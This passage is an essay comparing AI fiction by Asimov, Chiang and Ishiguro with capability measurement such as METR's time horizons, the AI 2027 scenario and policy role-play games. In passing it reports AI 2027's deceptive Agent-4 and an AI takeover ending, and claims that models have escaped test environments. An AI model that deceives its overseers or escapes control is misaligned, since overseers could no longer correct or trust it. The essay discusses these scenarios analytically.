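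The laws as Powell recites them also differ from the laws as the company built them. As worded, they are a strict ranking, in which any order, however casual, overrides self-protection, but Speedy's brain weighs them against each other. A strict ranking would have prevented the runaround, but it would also let a robot destroy itself over an idle request. Powell runs into another drawback of a strict ranking when he is out in the sun. The old robot he rode there comes to rescue him before Speedy does, and it keeps coming when he orders it to stay away, because no order can override the First Law. This scene should worry people who want to be able to stop a machine more than the circling does.

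The story leaves out most of what makes trained systems difficult. Powell can diagnose Speedy because he knows there are three laws and which one the company strengthened. Nobody writes laws of this kind into a language model. Its tendencies come from training and are spread over billions of numbers, none of which is labelled "self-protection". Developers may combine several weighted goals during training, and the story is a fair warning about that. But Speedy understands "human being" and "harm", whereas developers can't be sure that a model has learned the goals they intended.

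The lesson about weights doesn't depend on Speedy being humanlike. A delivery cart with the same weights would get stuck in the same place, even if it couldn't quote Gilbert and Sullivan as Speedy does. The characters try the humanlike reading first, and Donovan insists that Speedy is drunk and thinks they are playing games. Powell makes progress only when he stops treating this as an explanation and asks what the order was and what is in the ground.

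### Raising software

*The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010) follows a group of digital beings, called "digients", for more than a decade. A company called Blue Gamma sells them as talking pets that live in a virtual world, Data Earth. They start out knowing almost nothing and learn from the people who look after them. When the company fails, Ana, a former zookeeper who trained them, keeps one called Jax, and Derek, who designed their faces, keeps two, Marco and Polo. Years later everyone else moves to a newer virtual world, where these digients can't run until somebody pays to rewrite their software. They are left in a private copy of Data Earth with nobody to talk to but each other, their tutors and about twenty owners.

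Chiang varies the digients' upbringing almost as an experimenter would. Marco and Polo have the same digital genome, but Marco was already two years old when Polo was created, and their personalities differ. Some researchers collect digients that can read, leave them alone with a library and run them at high speed, hoping they will develop a civilisation. The digients forget their lessons and go feral. Another company breeds digients with obsessive personalities that will study for weeks with only tutoring software. One breed, the Draytas, is excellent at puzzles but can talk about nothing else.

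Ana concludes that there are no shortcuts, and that developing the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years. Chiang invented the story's results, so they can't show that she is right, and the history of language models counts against her. Developers have produced fluent conversation and skilled programming with months of training on text, whereas the digient Lolly, after more than ten years of patient teaching, programs like any other beginner. Ana's defenders could reply that the text records the experience of millions of people, so the developers relied on time that others had already spent. That may be right, but it is a different claim from Ana's, since it doesn't imply that anyone has to raise an AI.

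The treatment of **care** has lasted better. An abandoned animal may die or suffer neglect, but an owner can suspend a digient instantly and painlessly and restart it years later, so Chiang can ask what is wrong with abandoning someone who feels nothing while you are gone. Part of his answer comes from Tibo, a digient whose owner suspends him for a month. Tibo argues with his friends about when their last outing took place, and when they finally convince him, he is sad about the missing month rather than the outings. Another part is that owners always mean to restart their digients, but Ana has never heard of anyone doing so after more than six months.

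Companies do replace and retire chatbots, and people mind. Nautilus mentions a 49-year-old teacher in Texas who cried over the loss of an AI companion. The teacher's grief is real whether or not the chatbot had any experiences, but Tibo's sadness matters only if digients have feelings, which Chiang assumes throughout.

**Consent** becomes the issue when a company called Binary Desire offers to pay for the rewriting in return for the right to copy the digients and sell the copies as sexual partners. It would edit each copy's reward map, the part of the software that determines what a digient enjoys, until the copy fell in love with its customer. Ana calls this coercion, and the company's representative replies that humans don't choose their desires either.

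Marco is willing to let Binary Desire change what he likes, and he argues for it better than Derek argues against it. "All things I like now, I like because Blue Gamma made me like," he says, and nobody thinks that was wrong. Binary Desire would be doing the same thing, but with his agreement first. Derek answers that Blue Gamma gave him a liking for food in general and let him discover his own favourites. Marco doesn't find this very different, and it is hard to say he is mistaken.

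Ana's better reply is that Jax has never had a job or a romance, so he can't know what he would be agreeing to, perhaps for ever. But Derek notices that digients shut up in an empty world will never get that experience, so requiring it would keep them children unless someone rescued them. Ana also points out that the company plans to restore each copy from an earlier saved state and try again until it falls in love. Customers never have to accommodate a partner they can reset, and Ana doesn't think that is a relationship, whether or not it involves sex.

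Copying further complicates consent. Marco suggests that one copy of him could become a legal person while another goes to work for Binary Desire. The first gets the benefit of the bargain, while the second has to keep it and will have been edited to like it. Ordinary rules about consent assume that the person who agrees also bears the consequences, and this assumption fails once someone can copy that person.

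Derek finally signs. He tells himself that Marco may be mature enough by a digient's standards, and he may be right, but he reaches this view just when it suits him. Ana is about to take a job that would require her to wear a drug patch that makes her love the digients she trains, and Derek, who is in love with her, wants to spare her that. Chiang doesn't reveal whether Marco was ready, but someone with so much at stake clearly shouldn't be the only judge. An AI company that asks its own model whether it minds its work has the same conflict of interest, and the company has also trained the model that answers.

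All this happens under **commercial pressure**, with villains playing little part. Blue Gamma sells its digients cheaply and charges for their food, so its income falls when customers get bored and suspend them. Rewriting the software would be a reasonable expense for a company with several hundred thousand customers, but it is far too expensive for one with twenty. In *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Ted Chiang*, Wolfe (2010) remarks that the corporate world of the novella regards digients as marketable products rather than sentient beings. Joan Gordon goes further in *Winsome Ghosts in the Machine*, describing human and digital characters alike as trapped in the commercial system, emotionally as well as financially. For Yaziji (2024), in *The Moth and the Bat*, the owners' ethical problem is that digital capitalism has made the beings they raised obsolete.

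Ana also asks Exponential Appliances, a maker of household robots, for money. Its representative states the problem most bluntly: "We aren't looking for superintelligent employees, we're looking for superintelligent products." Ana thinks this is impossible, because the judgement the company wants comes from the same years of experience that give a digient a claim to respect. If she is wrong about experience, the company can have its product. What anyone owes to a system with good judgement then becomes a separate question, and the novella doesn't help much with it.

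In Nautilus, the Moral Machine researchers proposed turning the novella into a real experiment. Participants would spend an hour teaching a digient and then learn that it was due for deletion. They could let it be deleted and keep a $20 bonus, give up half the bonus to save it, or sell the rights to a company with vague intentions for another $5. The researchers could then change the price or have the digient express fear. This is a sensible way to measure attachment, but participants would care for the digient for an hour rather than ten years, and it would face deletion rather than isolation. The experiment would therefore reveal little about the kind of loyalty that interests Chiang.

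Chiang himself tests whether the digients need to be humanlike. Derek made their faces endearing because customers wouldn't put in the effort otherwise. The same software runs the Xenotherians, three-legged creatures with tentacles that speak only an artificial language, and very few people care what happens to them. Only one of their few remaining devotees deals with outsiders, and he would be willing to sell the creatures to Binary Desire, but the company isn't interested. Derek also shows his pandas a gardening robot that pulls weeds by instinct, and neither he nor the pandas seem to wonder whether it minds the work.

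Affection in the story depends heavily on charm, and a reader who sympathises with Jax is responding partly to Derek's work. That is useful to know about readers, but the argument about consent requires only a being with preferences that someone else can edit, so it would apply to a Xenotherian as well as to Marco. The commercial problem doesn't require a mind at all, since a hospital that depends on software from a bankrupt supplier also faces it.

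### A devoted machine with a false theory

The narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is Klara, an Artificial Friend, or robot companion for children. The New York Review of Books describes her as having a preprogrammed objective to befriend a lonely teenager. According to WritersMosaic's plot summary, fourteen-year-old Josie chooses her from a shop. Josie is "lifted", meaning that her parents had her genetically engineered, and the procedure has badly damaged her health.

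Klara believes that the Sun can cure her, and readers can follow how she came to think so. Artificial Friends run on sunlight, and The New Republic quotes Klara's account of how one of them grows lethargic after a few hours without it. From the shop window she sees a beggar and his dog lie down and concludes that they have died. When they are alive the next day, she credits the Sun with saving them by a special kind of nourishment. Sameer Rahim, reviewing the book in the Spectator, traces her faith to this scene. Her theory fits everything she has seen, but it rests on a mistaken observation and on the assumption that people work the way she does.

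She then acts on it. Diehl, in *Book Review*, describes how she goes to a barn on the horizon, where she thinks the Sun rests at night, and offers it a bargain. She will destroy a Cootings Machine, whose smoke hides the Sun, if the Sun will heal Josie. She gives up some of the fluid from her own head to damage one, accepting that she will never work as well again. Later, sunlight floods the sickroom and Josie begins to recover. Ishiguro doesn't say whether the Sun had anything to do with it. The Washington Examiner's *Nothing new under the sun* suggests that much of this could serve as a parody of prayer.

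The novel works as a thought experiment in which Klara's intentions are about as good as they could be but her beliefs are false. Alignment researchers often worry about a capable system with the wrong goal. Klara has the right goal and sacrifices herself for it, yet she still wrecks someone else's machine for no good reason. If someone had asked whether she wanted to help Josie, her answer would have been true and reassuring. To catch the mistake, they would have had to ask what she believed about the Sun, and she keeps most of that to herself.

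Her success makes things worse, because it looks like confirmation. Suppose a sceptic gives her theory a 1% chance of being true. Suppose also that Josie would have a 90% chance of recovering if it were true and a 30% chance otherwise. After the recovery, the probability of the theory is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

That is about 3%, so the sceptic should hardly change their mind. Klara was nearly certain beforehand and has no reason to become less certain. Paul Kincaid, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, calls Ishiguro's novels "tragedies of learning", about characters who miss what is in shadow because the bright part of their world dazzles them. He adds that Klara notices how much another Artificial Friend overlooks but never suspects that she does the same.

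This lesson also applies to systems that aren't humanlike. In the 1990s, researchers found that a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, but the program's data didn't show that this was the reason. A hospital that sent these patients home because of the program's predictions would have killed some of them. Like Klara, though without her devotion or religion, the program had reached a false conclusion from accurate but incomplete information. The real case is better evidence than the novel, but Klara's story is easier to remember and shows how the mistake would look to whoever was making it.

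Another experiment in the novel is about replacing a person. Josie's mother, Chrissie, takes her to sit for a portrait by a man called Capaldi, but the "portrait" is a replica of Josie's body. If Josie dies, Klara is to inhabit it and carry on as Josie. Mind Matters (2023) quotes Capaldi's argument that there is "nothing inside Josie that's beyond the Klaras of this world to continue", so the second Josie won't be a copy, and Chrissie will have every right to love her as she loves Josie now. Josie's father doubts this and asks Klara whether she believes in the human heart, in the poetic sense. The Christian Science Monitor's *‘Klara and the Sun’* takes the novel to be about what makes a person irreplaceable.

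Even if Capaldi is right that Klara could reproduce everything about Josie, it doesn't follow that the replica would be Josie. He is building it while Josie is alive. If Klara started using it now, Chrissie would have a daughter and a perfect imitation of her, and nobody would call them the same person. Josie's death wouldn't turn the imitation into Josie. By the end of the book, Klara reaches a similar view for a different reason. She thinks that what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her, so no replica could reproduce it.

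The machine in this story has to be humanlike because it is meant to imitate a particular person. Real products such as chatbots that imitate the dead are humanlike for the same reason, so this doesn't count against the story. The novel can't be used to predict whether these products comfort or harm people, but it helps separate the question of whether an imitation is accurate from whether it replaces the person. A company selling imitations might prefer to treat these as one question.

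### When the character is too human

In the London Review of Books' *Oh you darling robot*, Thomas Jones points out that Klara "isn't really a robot" but something much older, a fictional character. He thinks it may be impossible to write a novel that openly asks whether robots can be conscious or feel love, because once you make them characters "you aren't asking the question: you've already answered it". This seems right about consciousness. A narrator who tells us that she felt sadness has an inner life because the author gave her one, so we can't discover whether machines have one by reading her story closely. The same is true of Jax and the other digients.

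The objection doesn't apply to everything else. Chiang can assume that digients have feelings and still ask who may consent on their behalf, just as a mathematician can assume something unproved and see what follows. The result depends on that assumption, and readers go wrong only if they forget this. "Runaround" doesn't need the assumption, because its explanation of Speedy's behavior works even if Speedy has no conscious experience.

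Jo Lindsay Walton makes a broader complaint in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, a survey that concentrates on short science fiction from roughly the decade before 2024. Walton finds the genre "curiously slow" to portray machine learning. While real AI came to consist mostly of statistical models trained on large datasets, writers kept asking whether robots can love or will rebel. Even Hugh Howey's 2018 story "Machine Learning" is about robots on a building site who rise up against their masters.

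Walton thinks that humanlike characters are part of the problem, because many of the harms of AI have no human equivalent. Automated decisions can disadvantage a whole group without anyone disliking its members. Training a model uses energy, and surveillance gradually erodes privacy. An uprising represents these harms poorly. He compares the genre to a fashion for stories that encourage readers to sympathise with weapons, in a place where massacres happen every day.

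Walton is critical of *Klara and the Sun* in particular. Engineers call machine-learning models opaque because the patterns in them are very hard to translate into reasons people can understand. Late in the novel, Capaldi wants to open up Klara's "black box", but Walton objects that she is opaque only in the way people are, since she reflects on what she does and can explain it. This is a good objection to using Klara as a picture of how a model works. It is a weaker objection to the point about false beliefs, because a machine that could explain its theory but wasn't asked is, if anything, an easier case than one that couldn't.

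The comparison with weapons is unfair to Chiang, whose digients suffer from the commercial pressures that Walton wants writers to notice. One of the old preoccupations, escape, also looks less dated now that models from several companies have broken out of their test environments. But Walton's main point holds for all three stories. A reader could know them by heart and still not know that a model's behaviour depends on its training data, or that a company might use a model to decide who gets a loan.

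Chiang may never have meant to explain such things. He told Crockett in the interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* that he saw no clear impact of recent research on his fiction, which mostly grows out of philosophical questions. In his non-fiction he is a severe critic of generative AI. He told Charlie Jane Anders in October 2026 that it is very easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but very hard to see the reverse. He also finds it useful to think of AI as a political project that moves authority from individuals to central powers, a description from an essay by Ali Alkhatib. He observes that AI's promoters call it a mere tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will transform the world in a way that hammers don't.

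Anders had asked Chiang how anyone can write about conscious machines without adding to the hype. She worries that technology companies use science fiction as advertising, and whenever she mentions an artificial character she has invented, people ask how it relates to ChatGPT. Chiang suggested that a writer could make the failings of language models the subject, or invent an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. A story about conscious machines could also be set in the distant future, an alternative past or an invented world, so that readers don't take it as a prediction about the near future. Or the writer could explain how the fictional machine works, as science fiction did in Asimov's day, to make clear that it isn't a language model.

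These precautions are sensible. Distance makes a story less likely to mislead people about current products, but it also gives an official less reason to think the story is relevant to the decision at hand. The precautions also don't always work, and Chiang doesn't expect them to, since "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". In 2010 he took care to describe digients as the product of an artificial genome and years of upbringing, which makes them very different from a language model. Yet the proposal in Nautilus to turn his novella into an experiment, though neither careless nor hostile, introduces Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as the "nascent forms" of his digients.

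## Comparison with technical capability analysis

Chiang could decide what his digients were able to do, and Ishiguro could decide when the Sun came out, but people who measure AI systems have to work with the systems that exist. They give a system tasks and count how often it succeeds, and they usually learn nothing about what the people around it want. Applying both methods to the same question is a good way to see what each contributes, but this requires knowing how a measurement is made.

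### How long a task can it finish?

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. An employer can't do much with the news that a model scored 74% in an exam. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers therefore proposed to express a model's ability as a length of time. The method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes like this:

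1. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks as quickly as they can, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the average time (strictly, the geometric mean) of those who finished it.
2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps by itself, tries each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers check any runs that look like cheating.
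3. METR fits an S-shaped *logistic* curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success at any length of task.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the agent's *time horizon*.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 in favour on the short tasks and 4 to 1 against on the long ones. A logistic curve assumes that the odds change by the same factor each time the length doubles. There are four doublings between one hour and 16, and over them the odds fall by a factor of 16, so they halve at each doubling:

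| Length of task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

This agent has a time horizon of four hours. Its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 4/(4 + *t*), so an office that needed 99% reliability would have to limit the agent to tasks of about two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could make the result unreliable.

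A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chances on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks close to that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so the comparison is with a freelancer on the first day, not with someone who has worked there for years.

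In a January 2026 revision, METR (2026) estimated that the horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this guess already looked too low by March. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from the previous record of about five, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Extending the trend from that estimate to early December gives about 60 hours, with a range of 26 to 330 hours if the interval is extended in the same way.

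The uncertainty is so large because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail. It now warns that its estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable. The models are also much less reliable than the headline figure suggests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026 which estimated that the best public models had a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours, but an 80% success rate only on tasks of an hour and a half. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

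Statisticians have questioned the time horizon as a measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for a model. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's score.

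*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presented METR's new results, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that took judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that is about as close as capability analysis has come to testing AI in the humanities.

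### What METR could establish about Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed roughly 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

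The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled. The public part of the case uses a single index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

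The cause is harder to establish. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into training the models) didn't explain it. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

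software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × experiment compute⁰·⁴⁵

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also gives them four times the computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. The higher productivity alone would have made it 4⁰·⁵⁵ ≈ 2.1 times as fast, so AI accounts for a bit over a third of the gain in speed. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add computing power, and puts AI's share below half.

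Cotra, who took no part in the investigation, reaches a more dramatic conclusion with a similar formula. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), experiment compute grows no faster than before, so any acceleration must come from labour. Doubling overall progress then takes roughly a tenfold increase in researchers' effective speed, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra's analysis and the investigation differ mainly on how much computing power the researchers received.

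Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative, though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its calculations.

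The assessment also does not settle what happens next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes it as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power could slow it down. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

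### An agent in a housing office

Suppose a city gives an AI agent the job of deciding appeals from people who have been refused public housing. Testers can answer some of the questions that matter, while others are easier to think about with a character-centred story:

| Question | A way to approach it |
|---|---|
| Can the agent decide an appeal? | Run it on old appeals that experienced staff have already decided |
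| How often is it right? | Count the successes, separately for short and long cases |
| How soon will it manage the hardest cases? | Compare successive models and extend the trend |
| What will it cost? | Add the price of running it to the hours staff spend checking |
| Who defers to it? | Follow a caseworker who disagrees with a draft and has forty more to read |
| Who hides its errors? | Write the manager who promised the council that it worked |
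| Who is responsible for a wrong refusal? | Let everyone involved explain why it was someone else's job |
| What do people come to want? | Return to the office five years later |

The measurements are easy to turn into a plan. Suppose there are 1,000 appeals a week, each takes a caseworker an hour, and the agent gets 80% of them right. If checking a draft takes six minutes, staff would spend 100 hours a week checking and 200 redoing the bad ones, instead of 1,000 hours on appeals, a saving of 70%. A trial might well show that the agent isn't ready. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

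The plan assumes that the staff will find all 200 bad drafts. Someone writing a story about the office has to put a person at the desk, such as Marian, who decided appeals herself for eleven years. This morning she has approved thirty drafts, all of them fine, and the next one looks wrong to her. But it is better written than hers would be, and the last time she overruled the agent, her manager asked about the delay. She approves it, and although nobody has lied or broken a rule, a family spends another winter in a hostel.

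If people like Marian catch 90% of the bad drafts, the office sends out 20 wrong decisions a week. If they catch half, it sends out 100. The agent scores 80% in both cases, so testing the agent would not reveal this fivefold difference in harm.

The story can't show how much deference to expect, since its writer could just as easily have made Marian stubborn, but psychologists can measure deference. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. Those with the aid missed about 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. The rates may differ in a housing office, but the city could run its own test by putting known mistakes into the drafts. The story is useful if it persuades the city to run that test.

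History can show how managers respond when a system makes errors. For years, the British Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches over shortfalls that its accounting software had wrongly reported, and insisted that the software was reliable. The public inquiry into that scandal is probably a better starting point than a novel for learning how an organisation treats errors in a system it has vouched for.

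Stories seem to have the clearest advantage on the last question in the table. A survey conducted before the agent arrives can only measure what people want now. In five years tenants might prefer an instant refusal to a month of waiting, or Marian might no longer want to decide anything. Nobody knows how likely either change is, but a writer can make both understandable, and the city can then ask whether it would be happy with an office like that.

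### AI 2027

Some forecasters have tried to combine the two methods. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a scenario, meaning a dated, step-by-step account of a possible future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, was known for this kind of work because a scenario he wrote in 2021 had got a good deal right about chatbots and restrictions on chip exports.

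The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and soon does most of the company's research. A Chinese competitor is close behind. That autumn, staff find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, it goes back to an older system and humanity survives, though a handful of people gain enormous power.

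The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more enjoyable. Separate supplements set out the forecasts for computing power, security, the goals AIs would acquire, when a superhuman programmer would arrive, and how fast progress would be after that. The forecast of the programmer's arrival relied heavily on METR's measurements. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling them "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

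A physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed criticism of that part in June 2025. The forecast gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the time needed for infinitely many is

4 + 4(0.9) + 4(0.9)² + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On the accelerating curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts, so today's measurements matter much less than they appear to. If the best models had a horizon of one minute instead of one hour, steady doubling every four months would delay a one-month horizon (167 working hours) by almost two years. On the accelerating curve, the delay would be about eight and a half months. Titotal also thought the choice of this curve was insufficiently justified.

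Eli Lifland, who led the timelines forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended its general shape. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project without learning much more, so later doublings may well be easier. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure, and the forecast is very sensitive to that figure.

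Readers also checked the scenario against events. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, while the accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median estimate was already 2028, and 2027 was the single year the team considered most likely. In December 2025 the team released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the old one did. Early in 2026 it graded its 2025 predictions and found that the numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the forecast pace. At that rate, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028.

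By November 2026, the scenario could look too slow or far too fast, depending on the measure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers METR's estimate for Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. There, AI triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research in January 2027, while Cotra's conversion of METR's estimate gives a speedup of two to three times by October 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and finds that it overestimates the length of task an agent can complete with 80% success by a factor of more than 100. Both could be right, because an agent that fails at most long tasks can still speed up the work of people who give it short ones.

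Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government would pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. In the paper's scenario, this same reasoning leads to extinction. Two months later the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, though it had already favoured competition with China. The interview is good evidence that the story reached the White House, but not that it changed anything there.

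The narrative probably did help, since few officials would have read the supplements for pleasure. But it also makes the politics seem as well supported as the numbers. A reader can look up the reasons for expecting a certain amount of computing power in 2027, but no supplement forecasts how the committee will vote, and the two endings depend on that vote. The committee's members barely have names, let alone the sort of history that made Marian give way. Each added event also makes a story less probable as a whole, so even someone who accepts all the forecasts shouldn't expect events to follow the plot.

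### Playing the governments

Role-play is another way to find out how a committee might vote. In Intelligence Rising, an exercise that researchers connected with Cambridge helped develop, participants act as governments and AI companies. They choose what to research, whether to make agreements and how to respond to one another, while facilitators decide the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

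Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races between the teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. They also believe the exercise helped participants appreciate how complicated AI governance is.

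Role play can predict decisions well under the right conditions. In 2005 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave students disguised descriptions of real conflicts and had them act out the parties. The students reached the real parties' decision about 60% of the time, while game theory experts who only read the descriptions predicted it about 30% of the time. But those conflicts had already happened, so Green could describe the real parties' situation and check the result.

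Nobody can check a simulated race to build superintelligence against the outcome of a real one. The designers of Intelligence Rising had to decide which technologies were possible and how dangerous they would be, so when racing ends badly in the game, the result partly reflects their own view of racing. The participants mostly don't run governments, and they may take more risks in a game than they would if the consequences were real. The findings also come from the recollections of facilitators, who wanted the games to be instructive. Running 43 games with the same assumptions doesn't correct an error in those assumptions.

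The exercise is better evidence about the players than about the technology. If officials who intend to cooperate abandon an agreement within two hours, they have learned something about how hard it is to keep, whatever the real technology turns out to do. An organiser could learn more by changing one rule, such as whether teams can inspect each other's laboratories, and randomly assigning groups to each version.

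### When each method misleads

People make mistakes when they treat capability scores as predictions about institutions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, computers would read scans better than radiologists. Software became very good at reading many kinds of scan, yet in 2025 American hospitals still couldn't hire enough radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals, insurers and regulators generally wanted a doctor to take responsibility for the result. A conversation with a hospital lawyer would have raised the problem of responsibility, and a story set in a radiology department might have raised it too.

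A score can also be too reassuring. Testers only score an agent on the tasks they thought to include, and an office that learns its agent succeeds 95% of the time may stop looking for the failures in the other 5%. If those failures all affect tenants who write in poor English, the average won't show it.

Stories mislead readers who judge how common a danger is by how vividly it is described. An official who has just read about Agent-4 may pay for software to detect a scheming machine but do nothing about Marian's forty drafts before lunch. A reader who knows only Marian's story may assume that the machine never schemes. Neither story gives a probability, which the official needs to divide the budget between the two dangers.

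Dates cause similar trouble. By the time *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was no longer its lead author's median estimate, but people who remember the title will judge the argument by that year. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI programmer, many of them will probably dismiss the worry about deceptive AI too, although that worry doesn't depend on the date.

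## Historical cases: when fiction changed thinking about a dangerous technology

Many claims that a story changed history rest on no more evidence than Vance's interview provides for *AI 2027*. A convincing claim has to meet five conditions:

1. The person who made the decision had read or watched the work.
2. That person reacted to it on record, preferably at the time.
3. A decision then changed.
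4. The change lasted.
5. It would probably not have happened anyway.

Historians find the last condition the hardest to check, because they can't rerun a decade without the film. A film can also meet it only partly. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of passing a law, and the president watches a film one evening that raises the chance to 90%. The film has made a real difference, but if the law passes, there is still a two-in-three chance (60/90) that it would have passed anyway. Newspapers will probably credit the film in either case.

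A story can meet all five conditions and still be wrong about the technology, since they only test whether it had influence.

### Frankenstein without the novel

Critics of new technology have used the name Frankenstein for generations. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, an article on how the public learns about neuroscience, mentions that they used it against in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s, stem cell research in the early 2000s and, more recently, genetically modified food.

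Paul Lewis, who taught English at Boston College, seems to have coined "Frankenfood" in a June 1992 letter to the New York Times. The US Food and Drug Administration had just exempted genetically engineered crops from case-by-case review. Lewis wrote that if companies wanted to sell such food, perhaps it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". The earliest example of the longer form in Word Histories' *Frankenstein food* (2022) is a June 1994 letter to Newsday about engineered tomatoes.

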